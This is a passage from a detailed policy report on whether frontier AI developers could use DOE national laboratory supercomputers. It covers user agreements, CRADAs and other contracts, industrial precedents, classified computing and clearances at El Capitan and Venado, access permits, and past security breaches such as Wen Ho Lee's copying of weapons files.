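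Solar Turbines, a much smaller manufacturer owned by Caterpillar, had a problem with vibration in its gas turbines. The turbines burn a lean mixture of fuel and air to reduce pollution, which can set off pressure waves strong enough to damage the machine. Engineers often discover this only when they test a finished engine, and may then have to restart the design. The company's own computers could simulate only one burner.

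Solar Turbines and its software partner, Cascade Technologies, used a director's allocation on Summit to simulate a complete combustion chamber with 14 burners. The work took days instead of months and predicted the vibrations in their test cases for the first time, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility. The facility's account leaves out the hours used, the shape of the burners and the conditions that produced the vibrations. A publication was in preparation here too.

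Solar Turbines then expanded its own computing capacity by 230%, with hardware similar to Summit's. GE had done something similar years before. In AIwire's *Government Labs Give Enterprises a Supercomputing Boost*, Argonne's manager of industry partnerships said that GE bought its own Cray supercomputer after working at Argonne and Oak Ridge, and would never have done so without that experience. Working at the laboratories let both companies find out whether very large simulations were worth paying for.

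The startup Atomic Canyon's project is the closest of these cases to the proposals for frontier training because it involved AI. The company used the Frontier supercomputer to develop a model that searches millions of Nuclear Regulatory Commission documents, so that nuclear plants can deal with regulation faster. The 2024 assessment by Abraham and colleagues lists 4,633 node-hours for the project, or roughly half an hour of the whole machine. A search model trained on a regulator's files has some commercial value, but a foreign intelligence service would have little reason to steal it.

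### The 2012 House hearing

In June 2012 a House subcommittee held a hearing on DOE's user facilities. The witness list included scientists from GE and the drug company Eli Lilly, and the director of Oak Ridge's industrial program. The hearing's background paper (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Department of Energy User Facilities*, 2012) summarized a 2010 report by DOE advisers on how to attract more industrial users. The report covered facilities for chemistry and materials, such as X-ray sources, but several of its recommendations apply equally to computers.

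They wanted a quick route for urgent projects, more reviewers from industry, credit for technological as well as scientific value, and more uniform procedures across facilities. Oak Ridge's year-round director's allocation offers a quick route, but it supplied only 5% of the Frontier hours awarded to companies in 2024. ALCC helps newcomers by not requiring their software to be ready for the machine. There has been less progress on uniform procedures, and companies still face different contract terms at Oak Ridge and NERSC.

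The background paper repeated the rule that proprietary users pay in full. Two years after the hearing, DOE extended its exceptions to cover ALCC, partly because Congress wanted more contact with industry. This formally eased the price problem, but INCITE's own guidance did not reflect the change.

Boeing, Pratt & Whitney and the insurer FM later paused their use of Oak Ridge's largest machines while they decided how far to adopt graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing on Summit and Frontier. Boeing won an INCITE award on Frontier in 2024, its first since 2012.

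None of the advisers' recommendations in the paper dealt with theft or leaks. The paper also quotes DOE's definition of a user facility, which must be open to users "without regard to nationality or institutional affiliation". That rule is sensible for science but awkward for a company that wants to keep a foreign intelligence service out. Oak Ridge does vet its users. Applicants who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents need the laboratory's approval, and staff check everyone else against lists of restricted people and institutions, with help from the counterintelligence office if a name matches. But its center has almost 2,000 users a year from 25 countries, according to Shankar.

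The same definition says that a facility should not compete with what the private sector already offers. This suited GE and Solar Turbines, which used the laboratory machines because they had nothing as large themselves. The leading AI developers have bigger clusters of their own, so they would need another reason to use an open laboratory machine, namely better security.

### Protection from competitors and from states

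The best evidence that the centers can protect trade secrets is that rivals use the same machine. GE Aerospace and Pratt & Whitney, which compete to sell jet engines, both had projects on Frontier in 2024. Another sign is that most of the companies that won extra time on Summit in its final year had used it before. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Pioneering Frontier Meeting Industry at Scale* (2021) describes building trust with companies as a necessary part of the work. The center seems to have earned that trust, at least for simulation data.

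However, that evidence has a selection problem, because companies choose which work to bring to the centers and can run their most sensitive designs on their own computers. The figures also leave out companies that don't trust the centers at all.

Some of these users have secrets that states want. In 2021 a US jury convicted a Chinese intelligence officer of plotting to steal GE Aviation's fan technology through a GE employee. An employee or the company's own network is a better target than a laboratory machine, because either can give access to drawings, materials and manufacturing methods, and a simulation contains only part of that. By contrast, when a company trains an AI model, the file of weights on the machine is the finished product.

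Reports of attacks on the centers provide little evidence of how secure such a file would be. Oak Ridge's security team tracked 21 threats above the usual background level in 2024, and Abraham and colleagues report that none of them led to a compromise. This is mildly reassuring, but the count is the center's own and includes only what the team noticed. They also acknowledge that emergency software fixes are hard to install quickly on these machines, because staff may have to rebuild scientific programs and check that they still give correct results.

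The lack of any publicly known theft of company data from these machines is also weak evidence that they are secure, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that if Frontier were vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service, there would be a 20% chance that the service had stolen company data from it, and a 30% chance that such a theft would become public. The public would then hear of no theft 94% of the time, compared with 100% if Frontier were perfectly secure. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after years of silence, put the chance that Frontier is secure at just under 52%. If Frontier had held the weights of a leading AI model and the chance of theft had been 90%, the same silence would raise the figure only to 58%, because most thefts would still not become public.

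## Cooperative research contracts and paid work

A user agreement suits a company that has its own experts and needs only the machine. Other companies also want help from the laboratory's staff, such as the physicists who wrote a simulation program, and DOE has three types of contract for this. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a laboratory and a company do research together. In a strategic partnership project, the laboratory does a defined job for a paying customer. An agreement for commercializing technology (ACT) also covers paid work, but the laboratory contractor takes on some of the customer's risk and may charge extra for it.

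All three can cover classified work, which the NERSC user agreement bans. An AI developer that wants protection from foreign states is therefore more likely to use one of them.

### The 1989 law

Congress created CRADAs in 1986, but only for laboratories staffed by federal employees, which excluded nearly all of DOE's laboratories. The National Competitiveness Technology Transfer Act of 1989 let laboratory contractors sign them too and made transferring technology to industry part of the laboratories' mission, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2026).

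Senator Pete Domenici, whose state of New Mexico has two of the three weapons laboratories, had drafted a bill along these lines that January. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy National Laboratory Cooperative Research and Technology Competitiveness Act* (1989) was meant to make American industry more competitive while keeping weapons work the weapons complex's primary mission. It would have limited the outside money a laboratory could take under these agreements to 10% of its budget, unless the energy secretary approved more. A proposed agreement would have gone ahead if DOE didn't respond within 30 days.

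Current law is stricter about approval. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, DOE has 30 days to approve a proposed CRADA, reject it or ask for changes, but the CRADA isn't automatically approved if DOE doesn't respond in time. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and inventions but can't give the company money. The company can contribute any of these or money. The research must fit the laboratory's mission.

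### Which contract fits

IBM reduced the choice to three questions in its *CRADA, WFO, PUA and NPUA Comparison Table*, which goes on to suggest 49 pages of changes to DOE's standard contracts:

1. Does the company pay any of the laboratory's costs? If not, it signs a non-proprietary user agreement.
2. If it does pay, does it need more than incidental help from laboratory staff? If not, it signs a proprietary user agreement and pays full cost.
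3. If it needs the staff, is it hiring them or doing research with them? Hiring them calls for a strategic partnership project at full cost (IBM uses the old name, "work for others"). Joint research calls for a CRADA, at full or partial cost.

The engine manufacturer would sign a proprietary user agreement if it only wanted time on Frontier. If it paid Oak Ridge's specialists to write a turbulence program for it, the work would be a strategic partnership project. If its own engineers developed the program with those specialists, it would need a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA).

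IBM's chain is still a good guide, but current rules complicate it in a few places. A company that pays none of the laboratory's costs can still have a CRADA, because the law allows these agreements "with or without reimbursement" as long as the company contributes something. User agreements are available only at facilities that DOE has designated for them. For other facilities, DOE points companies to CRADAs and paid work, so a company might need one of those contracts just to use a machine. The chain also leaves out ACT.

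The Department of Energy's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026) requires that paid work benefit the laboratory's mission and, like use of the open machines, not compete with American companies. An AI developer that wanted only computing time would again have to argue that it needed the laboratory's security. The CRADA order has no such ban on competition, but it requires joint research. A project on protecting model weights would meet that requirement much better than a training run in which the laboratory only operated the machines.

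The table below combines information from the 2026 orders and a 2016 guide by DOE and laboratory staff (Furey, Stolworthy and colleagues, *Guide to Partnering with DOE's National Laboratories*).

| | CRADA | Strategic partnership project | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Company, DOE or both | Company, at full cost | Company, at full cost plus a negotiated extra |
| Who does the work | Laboratory and company | Laboratory | Laboratory |
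| Who owns inventions | Each side owns its own; the company has an option on an exclusive license to the laboratory's | Usually the company | Whichever side the agreement names |
| How long results stay confidential | Up to 5 years, or up to 30 with DOE's approval | Often indefinitely | Often indefinitely |
| Who approves | DOE, or the contractor within limits DOE has set | As for a CRADA | DOE |

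The ownership terms for paid work apply to an American company spending its own money. If the money comes from a federal grant, the laboratory can claim the inventions and the government gets unlimited rights in the data. The government can also reserve a limited research license under either kind of paid contract, in which case confidentiality lasts only five years.

### What stays confidential

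Under a CRADA, the law forbids disclosure of trade secrets that the company brings to the project, with no time limit. DOE can also block the release of new results for up to five years after researchers produce them, if the results would count as trade secrets had a company supplied them. During that time, the public can't obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act.

Five years was too short for technologies that take decades to reach the market, such as new reactors. In 2021 Congress let agencies protect information for up to 30 years in total where it could reasonably need that long. Under the Department of Energy's *Interim General Guidance Regarding Up to Thirty-Year Protected CRADA Information*, issued in July 2022, the parties had to list each category of information and justify the period they wanted. The contracting officer (the federal official who administers the laboratory's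 contract), the program funding the work and DOE's patent lawyers had to agree. One acceptable reason was the risk that hostile foreign actors would acquire the information and hurt the company's chances of selling the technology. The 2026 order lets DOE grant the longer period in advance for a class of projects.

If a developer and a laboratory trained a model together under a CRADA, the weights would probably count as new results. Five years of confidentiality would usually be enough commercially, since rivals overtake most models much sooner. The government's rights are a bigger problem. DOE's order requires every CRADA to give the government rights to use intellectual property developed in the project, whereas a proprietary user agreement gives the government no general license. The laboratory must also send a final report to the Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI),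 which describes the report as a way to make results known to other DOE contractors. A developer would want the contract to state that the report need not include the weights.

### Cost, delay and DOE's response

Companies have complained about the price and terms of CRADAs and paid work. According to Furey and colleagues, a company paying for the work must pay the full amount in advance or make a first payment that includes a reserve of at least 60 days' costs. Some laboratories require 90 days. DOE can add an administrative charge of up to 3%. Its *Pricing Departmental Materials and Services* (2026) exempts contributions in kind from this charge. As under a user agreement, the company must normally also cover general and product liability claims.

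A review by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that advises the government, picked out three of these complaints: companies had to assume all the risk, pay in advance and accept rigid patent terms. IDA describes ACT as DOE's attempt to fix these problems. When eight laboratories began a trial, NS Energy reported that Steven Chu, then energy secretary, had promised ACT would "cut red tape". DOE's *Agreements in Commercializing Technologies (ACT)* (2018) made the scheme permanent.

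ACT lets the contractor act as a private business. Under the standard clause, *Agreements for commercializing technology* (2024), the government isn't a party to the deal. The contractor pays DOE in advance, collects from the customer on whatever schedule the two of them agree, and can guarantee the result. DOE's contracting officer tries to decide within 10 business days, and can give a preliminary answer in three so that work can start at the contractor's risk. The 10 days begin only when the paperwork is complete, including a cost estimate, environmental documents and a signed statement that the customer knows about the other two contracts.

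In principle, an AI developer could use ACT to negotiate compensation for stolen weights, which a user agreement doesn't offer. But a contractor that earns a fee of a few percent for running a laboratory is unlikely to insure an asset worth billions of dollars. ACT work also gets no priority over DOE's own. If the two conflict, DOE can stop the customer's project, and the contractor bears the cost.

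DOE most recently responded to complaints about delay in two orders it issued on August 5, 2026. A contracting officer can now approve a "master scope of work", a general description of acceptable projects, and the contractor can then approve individual CRADAs and paid projects that fit it. The orders take effect as DOE adds them to each laboratory's contract. *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* (2026) shows that the contract for Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, included both orders by August 18.

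Frontier AI training probably wouldn't benefit much from the quicker route, which is for projects with little national security risk. Classified work can use it only if the responsible federal security official specifically agrees. DOE's intelligence office must approve anything related to intelligence programs. Projects in restricted fields with partners from "countries of risk" need an exemption from a DOE under secretary.

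### Supercomputing with Cray and smaller manufacturers

The largest early test of CRADAs in computing began in 1994, when Los Alamos and Livermore joined with the supercomputer maker Cray Research and 15 other companies to write industrial software for massively parallel computers, which split a calculation among hundreds of processors. Tech Monitor put the deal at $52 million, half of it from the government. *State of the Laboratory* gives the same total over three years, but *Parallel Computing Applications and Environment on the T3D* (Koniges and Jette, 1997) puts it at about $40 million. Cray supplied each laboratory with a 128-processor T3D computer on a shared-cost basis.

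Livermore had nine projects. Alcoa worked on metal forming, AT&T on the microscopic behavior of chips, and Boeing on how new aircraft would affect the atmosphere. Some of the laboratory's software originated in weapons programs, but the T3D was unclassified, so the companies got technology from the classified side of the laboratory without having to work there.

Los Alamos had seven projects. In one, Amoco contributed its own program for simulating oil reservoirs, and the partners planned to offer the improved version to the whole petroleum industry (Wienke, *Collaborations with Industry on Parallel Computing*). An AI developer could hardly share its main product this way, although an oil company might accept sharing a general tool.

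The agreement gave the companies and laboratories a useful machine. Livermore doubled its T3D to 256 processors, and a new scheduling program it wrote with Cray raised weekly use above 95%. Users could run problems needing roughly ten times as much memory as an older Cray machine allowed. Koniges and Jette say less about what the companies gained commercially. By 1997 the T3D was about a quarter as fast as its successor, so a company that relied on that one computer would soon have fallen behind.

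High Performance Computing for Energy Innovation (HPC4EI), which Livermore leads, offers something similar on a much smaller scale. It pairs manufacturers with laboratory scientists who can simulate a factory process or a product. DOE typically pays the laboratory a few hundred thousand dollars per project, and the company adds at least a fifth as much in cash or staff time. In an early project, Procter & Gamble and Livermore simulated thousands of fibers in paper products, aiming to use less pulp.

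To save time, the program's website offers the Department of Energy's *Short-Form Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2016), along with a longer model contract for companies that want substantial changes. A standard form is sensible for a project of this size, but an AI developer bringing weights worth billions of dollars would need to change much of it.

### Chip lithography for Intel and its rivals

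The lithography agreement shows how much private money a CRADA can handle. Chipmakers use light to print circuits on silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Defense research in the 1980s gave scientists at Sandia and Livermore the skills to try extreme ultraviolet light, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Extreme Ultra Violet Lithography (EUVL) Milestone Celebration Background*.

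In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola agreed to pay DOE $250 million over three years through a joint company. The money covered the full cost of the work at Sandia, Livermore and Berkeley, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997). Other American companies could join for at least $5 million. DOE justified the project partly by its value to the nuclear arsenal, which satisfied the rule that a CRADA must serve the laboratory's mission.

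The work took longer than planned. Sandia Lab News' *EUVL CRADA extended to 2005* called the agreement DOE's largest CRADA ever and reported that the extension allowed up to $65 million more. One remaining problem was that the tools processed silicon wafers too slowly. Sandia National Laboratories' *Decades of innovation* later put the whole program at $300 million.

The technology eventually succeeded, and the most advanced AI chips depend on it, but American funding and laboratories did not keep the industry in the United States. The only company that makes the machines is ASML, which is Dutch. ASML later signed a CRADA with Livermore to simulate the plasma that produces the light, as I-Connect007 reported. The machines cost roughly $350 million each, according to insideHPC's *Taking on ASML* (2025), and the US government is now putting $150 million into xLight, an American startup that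 hopes to supply part of the technology.

The agreement is an encouraging precedent for funding AI work, but much less so for protecting secrets. Intel and AMD were direct competitors, but they were paying for a tool that both hoped to buy, and each kept its chip designs to itself, whereas frontier AI developers compete on the model itself.

### Uranium centrifuges inside the secrecy system

The closest precedent for commercial development inside the secrecy system is uranium enrichment. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the isotope that reactors need. The same machine can also make bomb material, so the law treats the important design details as nuclear secrets even when a private company pays for the work.

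USEC was a government enrichment business until it was privatized in 1998. It needed a cheaper process than its old plants used, so in the early 2000s it revived a centrifuge that DOE had developed and abandoned in 1985. USEC paid for the work under a CRADA with UT-Battelle, the contractor at Oak Ridge, whose staff helped it update and test the design.

Because USEC worked with nuclear secrets, its employees and suppliers needed clearances before they could see the sensitive parts of the design, and the government had to approve the buildings and computers that held it. USEC also had to show that no foreign owner or investor could control it, which restricted where it could raise money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed its enrichment sites. USEC couldn't publish the design or sell it abroad without permission, no matter how much it had spent improving it.

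USEC ran a group of test machines in Ohio but couldn't finance a full commercial plant, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2014. It survived as Centrus Energy, which now enriches uranium there for DOE. USEC's experience shows that a private company can develop a commercial technology with a laboratory under government secrecy. But USEC started with a design that was already secret and a workforce used to clearances, whereas an AI developer would have to bring in researchers who had worked in the open, many of them foreign citizens.

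USEC could also sell its product without giving away the secret, because enriched uranium doesn't reveal how the centrifuge works. An AI company could similarly keep its weights at a secure site and sell only the model's answers. But an AI service exchanges data with its customers constantly, whereas a fuel supplier makes occasional shipments, so the company would need a permanent connection between the secure site and the internet, and enough computers inside the site to serve all its customers.

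## How classified supercomputing works and who may use it

The laboratories' classified supercomputers have no connection to the internet, and they have other protections too. To steal a warhead simulation from El Capitan, someone would have to enter a guarded building, log in as a person with a clearance, open files that belong to a particular project, and get the data out of the room.

### The building, the network and the drives

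Visitors to El Capitan normally have to leave their phones outside, because phones contain cameras, microphones and radios. ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* (2025) describes an exception at the machine's dedication in January 2025, when Livermore let a journalist take his phone into the computer room. Livermore vetted the guests in advance, gave them badges and escorted them. El Capitan was still on an open network, so the journalist was very unlikely to capture any secrets.

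A classified machine has its own cables, storage and terminals. Its users work in secure buildings, and their terminals are not connected to the ordinary office network. Scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia can still use El Capitan from their own sites, over links that encrypt data before it leaves one building and decrypt it in another. Livermore is also the main data center for the Enterprise Secure Network Hub, a shared classified computing environment that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes as a way to speed up design work across the weapons complex. Sharing saves the government from buying the same machine three times, but it also lets people at several sites reach the same systems.

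Classified systems have no internet connection, so portable storage is the obvious way to move data in or out. As a rule, a drive connected to a classified system becomes classified itself, and the laboratory must label it, lock it up and eventually destroy it. A trained reviewer must check unclassified results before staff can take them out. Reviewers can read a report or look at a graph, but they can't check two terabytes of model weights for secrets by reading them. A developer that trained a model on a classified system could therefore have great trouble getting permission to remove the weights.

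A federal official also has to authorize each system before it handles classified data. The laboratory writes a security plan, assessors test whether the protections work, and the official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The official may have to reconsider that decision after a major change to the system.

Defense industry figures give a rough idea of how long such approvals take. The Pentagon's industrial security agency takes an average of 64 days to assess and authorize a contractor's classified system, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), though most of those systems are far smaller than a supercomputer. Accrediting secure buildings takes longer, and contractors at the same meeting complained of waiting 12 to 18 months.

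### Clearances and the need to know

The Department of Energy (DOE) has its own clearances for nuclear secrets, which the law calls Restricted Data. This covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Under DOE's *Personnel Security* (2022), a Q authorization can give access to Restricted Data at every level, while an L authorization covers only the lowest level, Confidential. Q and L correspond roughly to the Top Secret and Secret clearances elsewhere in the government. However, a Top Secret clearance doesn't include a Q, so it doesn't by itself allow a military officer to see warhead designs.

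A Q clearance takes about half a year to get. The Information Security Oversight Office's charts show monthly averages of 153 and 187 days for DOE contractors' new Q clearances in 2025. The lower-level clearance took 96 days in early 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025). DOE is no slower than other agencies. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* (2026) reports a government-wide average of 205 days for Top Secret clearances in the last quarter of 2025. The DOE contractor and government-wide averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

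Older figures are less reliable. ClearanceJobs reported that clearances at DOE's higher level took 144 to 174 days in fiscal 2024. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined that year's data from DOE and six other agencies and found that 86% of the timeliness figures it analyzed were inaccurate. Most of the errors came from a calculation method that made the process look faster than it was. Officials told GAO that they had corrected the method for data from fiscal 2025 onward, so the correction may explain part of the apparent slowdown at DOE.

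DOE contractors received about 9,300 decisions on new clearances at the higher level in 2025. Clearing a thousand researchers at an AI developer would add about a tenth to a year's workload, which seems manageable. Eligibility would be a bigger obstacle, because only US citizens can get a clearance. In rare cases, a foreigner can receive limited access if a DOE mission urgently needs their unusual skills and no qualified citizen is available. Even then, they may see only what the government could release to their home country. The developer also couldn't clear its staff ahead of a possible agreement, because DOE forbids requesting clearances merely to create a pool of cleared employees or to prepare for "unspecified classified work".

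DOE now continuously monitors records about people with clearances instead of reinvestigating them on a fixed schedule. It opens a new investigation only if it can't resolve an alert or something the employee has reported. Decisions on higher-level reinvestigations of contractor staff fell from 307 in the first quarter of 2025 to 44 in the fourth. Continuous checks should reveal an arrest much sooner than a review every few years would, but they may miss an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service if the recruitment leaves no record.

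The need-to-know rule narrows access further. DOE puts the most dangerous weapons data in categories called Sigmas. Department of Energy (2010) restricts access to Sigma 14 and Sigma 15, which cover information that could help someone set off a nuclear weapon without authorization or prevent its authorized use. On a shared computer, administrators put users into groups, and the operating system blocks anyone outside a project's group from opening its files. The same method would suit model weights, because most people who work with a model need to run it and few need to copy the weights.

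### From open testing to the classified side

New supercomputers start out unclassified because thousands of their parts may fail in the first months, and the manufacturer's engineers, many of whom have no clearance, need access to the machine. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) describes how this worked at Livermore.

The computing hardware arrived between March and May 2024, and staff from the manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), installed it. Livermore's administrators got access in June, followed by the first users on the Collaboration Zone, the laboratory's most open computing network. HPE ran test programs on subjects ranging from cosmology to neural networks, and Livermore accepted the machine in October.

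The weapons laboratories also had to check that their own software would work, so they tried unclassified programs first. One, Ares, simulated fluids mixing on a grid of 97.5 billion cells. It did four times as much work as it had on Sierra, Livermore's previous flagship, with half as many nodes. Companies helped prepare the software. Sandia Lab News describes multi-day hackathons that led to regular meetings between the laboratories' programmers and suppliers' staff, who often came from three or four different employers.

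Livermore moved El Capitan to the classified side, a step it calls a "swing", in March 2025, about nine months after administrators first logged in to the machine on the open side. Salem (2024) reported in *Wrap up* in December 2024 that officials were aiming for mid-March, and LeGendre and Bertsch's count of jobs on the open side stops on March 16.

Researchers used Venado, at Los Alamos, for about a year of open science after it opened in April 2024, studying materials, disease and the electricity grid. In May 2025, the laboratory announced that Venado was moving to a classified network. Mark Chadwick, a senior manager, said this had always been the plan but had happened quickly because AI was advancing so fast (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science*, 2025). A company with a project on an open machine at a weapons laboratory would therefore need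 to ask how long the machine will stay open.

### Repairs and updates after the move

A laboratory could return a machine to the open side, but it would have to show that no classified data remained on it. El Capitan has more than 11,000 nodes, and its fast storage uses solid-state drives, which are hard to erase reliably. These drives spread data across many memory cells to reduce wear, so saving a new version of a file may leave the old one behind. In March 2026, DOE told the industrial security committee that it had final procedures for cleaning these drives in several situations where classified data had contaminated them. Those procedures help after an accidental spill, but they wouldn't make it practical to clean an entire supercomputer that had held warhead simulations for years. Replacing the storage would probably be easier.

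Repairs are also harder. An engineer without a clearance needs an escort and can't look at the screens, so the supplier has to provide cleared staff or train the laboratory's own. Chips that lose their contents when the power goes off can usually leave the building under an approved procedure. The laboratory destroys failed drives because they ordinarily can't leave, so the manufacturer can't examine them to find out why they failed. Even an error log may need a review before it can go to the company that wrote the software.

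It's often easier to reproduce the fault on an unclassified machine. Livermore has one called Tuolumne, with the same type of processors as El Capitan, where suppliers can investigate a problem without seeing classified data. The laboratory also gives El Capitan's users direct access to HPE's original programming tools, partly because these are better for reproducing bugs than Livermore's modified versions.

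Classified supercomputers need software from outside. El Capitan's operating system is based on a commercial version of Linux, so its administrators have to bring in security updates, check them and install them without an internet connection. Weapons scientists can tolerate this because they use some programs for decades, but AI researchers change their software much more often, and many download new packages every day.

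### Mission and Vision

Venado's move left Los Alamos with less computing power for open AI research. In August 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration promised another AI machine for basic science in 2026 (*NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models*, 2025). Two months later, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced Vision, an unclassified machine for 2027. If these were the same project, open researchers would go about two years without a replacement.

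Vision's classified counterpart, Mission, will replace Crossroads. HPE is building both machines with Nvidia processors, and Los Alamos expects them to have similar AI capabilities. Scientists will use Vision for research on materials, energy and medicine, and for unclassified research relevant to national security. Nvidia says they can train models and test methods there "before moving into higher-consequence work". This suits the security rules, which let a model trained on Vision move to Mission fairly easily but prevent a model trained on Mission's classified data from moving to Vision.

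The first part of Mission is a small system called Starlight, which Los Alamos expected later in 2026. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026), it has two racks, apparently with 72 Rubin AI processors in each. The laboratory says each Rubin processor should deliver more than 12 times the AI performance of one of Venado's 2,560 processors. On those figures, Starlight would do about two-thirds as much AI work as all of Venado, though the comparison probably depends partly on the new chips' use of less precise numbers. HPE promises a smaller improvement for the full Mission system, four times the performance of its predecessor.

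Los Alamos says both machines will be "multi-tenant", meaning they can serve several groups of users at once while keeping the groups and their work separate. Cloud companies use the same word for renting one computer to many customers, but on Mission the tenants would be different groups of cleared scientists. The laboratory's announcement doesn't mention outside companies. A third new machine, Veritas, will serve the laboratory's own research program.

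### Who uses the machines

Scientists from Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia share El Capitan and Venado. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) lists El Capitan's main jobs as maintaining the aging stockpile and developing two new warheads, the W87-1 and the W93. It also plans to use the machine for AI assistants trained on classified data. Since a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, such an assistant's weights would have to stay classified. On Venado, the laboratories study how plutonium ages and how to prevent AI from helping people create biological threats.

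The weapons laboratories allocate time on El Capitan through an internal process called the Advanced Technology Computing Campaign, which they recently revised to reduce paperwork. El Capitan has no public competitions for time like those for Frontier and Aurora.

Private firms do much of the work around these machines, but they do it for the government. HPE built El Capitan with AMD's chips and Venado with Nvidia's. Lynx, a Livermore cluster that entered production in June 2026 and will do some classified work, came out of research that NNSA carried out with the network supplier Cornelis, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026). The contractors that employ the laboratories' scientists are also private organizations, and other companies supply cleared technicians and specialized parts.

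There appears to be no public record of a company running its own commercial work on a classified laboratory supercomputer. The laboratories' accounts of El Capitan and Venado describe only government work. OpenAI's models run on Venado, but they serve the laboratories' researchers. USEC's centrifuge project was commercial and subject to classification rules, but its purpose was to build and test hardware.

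A company could have run a small job on El Capitan without outsiders noticing, because they know much less about who uses it than about who uses Frontier, where Oak Ridge publishes the hours used by individual companies. Training a frontier AI model would be harder to hide, because it would occupy the whole machine for months and displace weapons work.

CRADAs and paid projects can cover classified work, so the lack of examples doesn't mean that the law forbids it. But most companies would gain little from it. An engine manufacturer, for example, can already keep a design confidential on Frontier without waiting half a year for its engineers' clearances or asking a reviewer to release its results.

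A Defense Department pilot program comes closer to rented classified computing. The program, which Congress created in the 2025 defense act, lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a commercial provider's systems instead of building their own secure facilities. These customers still do government work, and the computers don't belong to a national laboratory.

### Access permits for nuclear secrets

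The Atomic Energy Act allows companies to use some nuclear secrets in their own business. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*, a company can ask DOE for an access permit, which covers information about civil uses of nuclear energy. For example, a company designing a reactor could ask to see classified research on fuel materials. The applicant must name its directors and main officers, give their citizenship, disclose any foreign control and explain how it would use the information. It usually has to show only a potential use for Confidential data, but it must show that it needs Secret data for particular work.

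The permit excludes Top Secret information and anything about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, which rules out most of El Capitan's work. Some of the information it does cover is left over from the Cold War, such as research on nuclear-powered ramjets and rockets.

A permit normally lasts two years, and the company can renew it. Each employee who sees the data still needs a personal clearance, and the company pays any charges for it. The company must also protect the data at its own site. *Safeguarding of Restricted Data by Access Permittees*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, has rules on facility approval, guards, computers, networks and the destruction of classified material. *Protection of Restricted Data while in use*, also in the Code, requires someone with the right clearance and a need to know to keep the material under their direct control. DOE can approve the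 permit holder's own premises for this, according to the definitions on Chan Robles, an online law library.

The conditions are stricter for uranium enrichment, USEC's field. A company must meet the rules on foreign ownership and secrecy that applied to USEC and pay $25,000 for full technical access. It must also report its results to DOE every quarter, let officials inspect its equipment and data, and license its inventions and technical data to the government for a reasonable royalty.

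These permit rules may eventually lapse. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have made them expire after five years unless DOE extended them. DOE withdrew it on July 9, 2026, after critical comments, but an identical proposal was still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

Access permits are a poor model for frontier AI training. A permit lets a company take government information to its own secure building, but an AI developer would want to bring its own information into a government facility. A permit would not give the developer time on a laboratory computer or require DOE to guard the developer's weights. The weights also would not ordinarily count as Restricted Data, since a general AI model isn't information about nuclear weapons or materials.

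## Security breaches and audits at the laboratories

In the two best-documented losses of nuclear secrets from the laboratories' computers, people with clearances copied the data and took it out. Foreign hackers have also broken in several times but, as far as the public knows, only into unclassified systems.

### Wen Ho Lee's tapes

Wen Ho Lee worked in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs thermonuclear weapons. In 1993 and 1994 he moved secret weapons files to the unclassified side of the laboratory's computer system and copied them onto portable tapes. Reno and Freeh (2000), in *Statement for the Record*, told the Senate how he did it. (Janet Reno was the attorney general and Louis Freeh ran the FBI, so this is the prosecution's account.)

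At the time, Los Alamos ran classified and unclassified computing on one system, divided into partitions that shared a common file store. Scientists with clearances often moved unclassified work to the secure partition, where they had more computing power, and later needed to move the results back. A computer called Machine C let them do this, but it relied on the user to label each file correctly.

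Lee saved classified files with a command that marked them as unclassified, sent them through Machine C and stored them on the open side. Anyone on the internet with his password, or a capable hacker, could then have reached them. His own computer had no tape drive, so he made the tapes on a colleague's machine outside the division. The work took nearly 40 hours over 70 days. In 1997 the laboratory began letting users attach tape drives directly to secure computers, and Lee made another tape without needing Machine C.

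According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the files included the exact dimensions of modern warheads, results from more than 1,000 nuclear tests, and programs that simulate a thermonuclear explosion. The files totaled hundreds of megabytes, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's weights.

The system logged each transfer under Lee's user number, but apparently nobody checked the logs. Some of the files stayed on the open side for up to six years. The FBI found out in March 1999, when it searched Lee's office while investigating the suspected loss of a different secret, the design of the W88 warhead. A notebook there listed the files, most of which Lee had deleted by then. DOE had removed his access to X Division in December 1998, but the computer help desk didn't know and reactivated his account.

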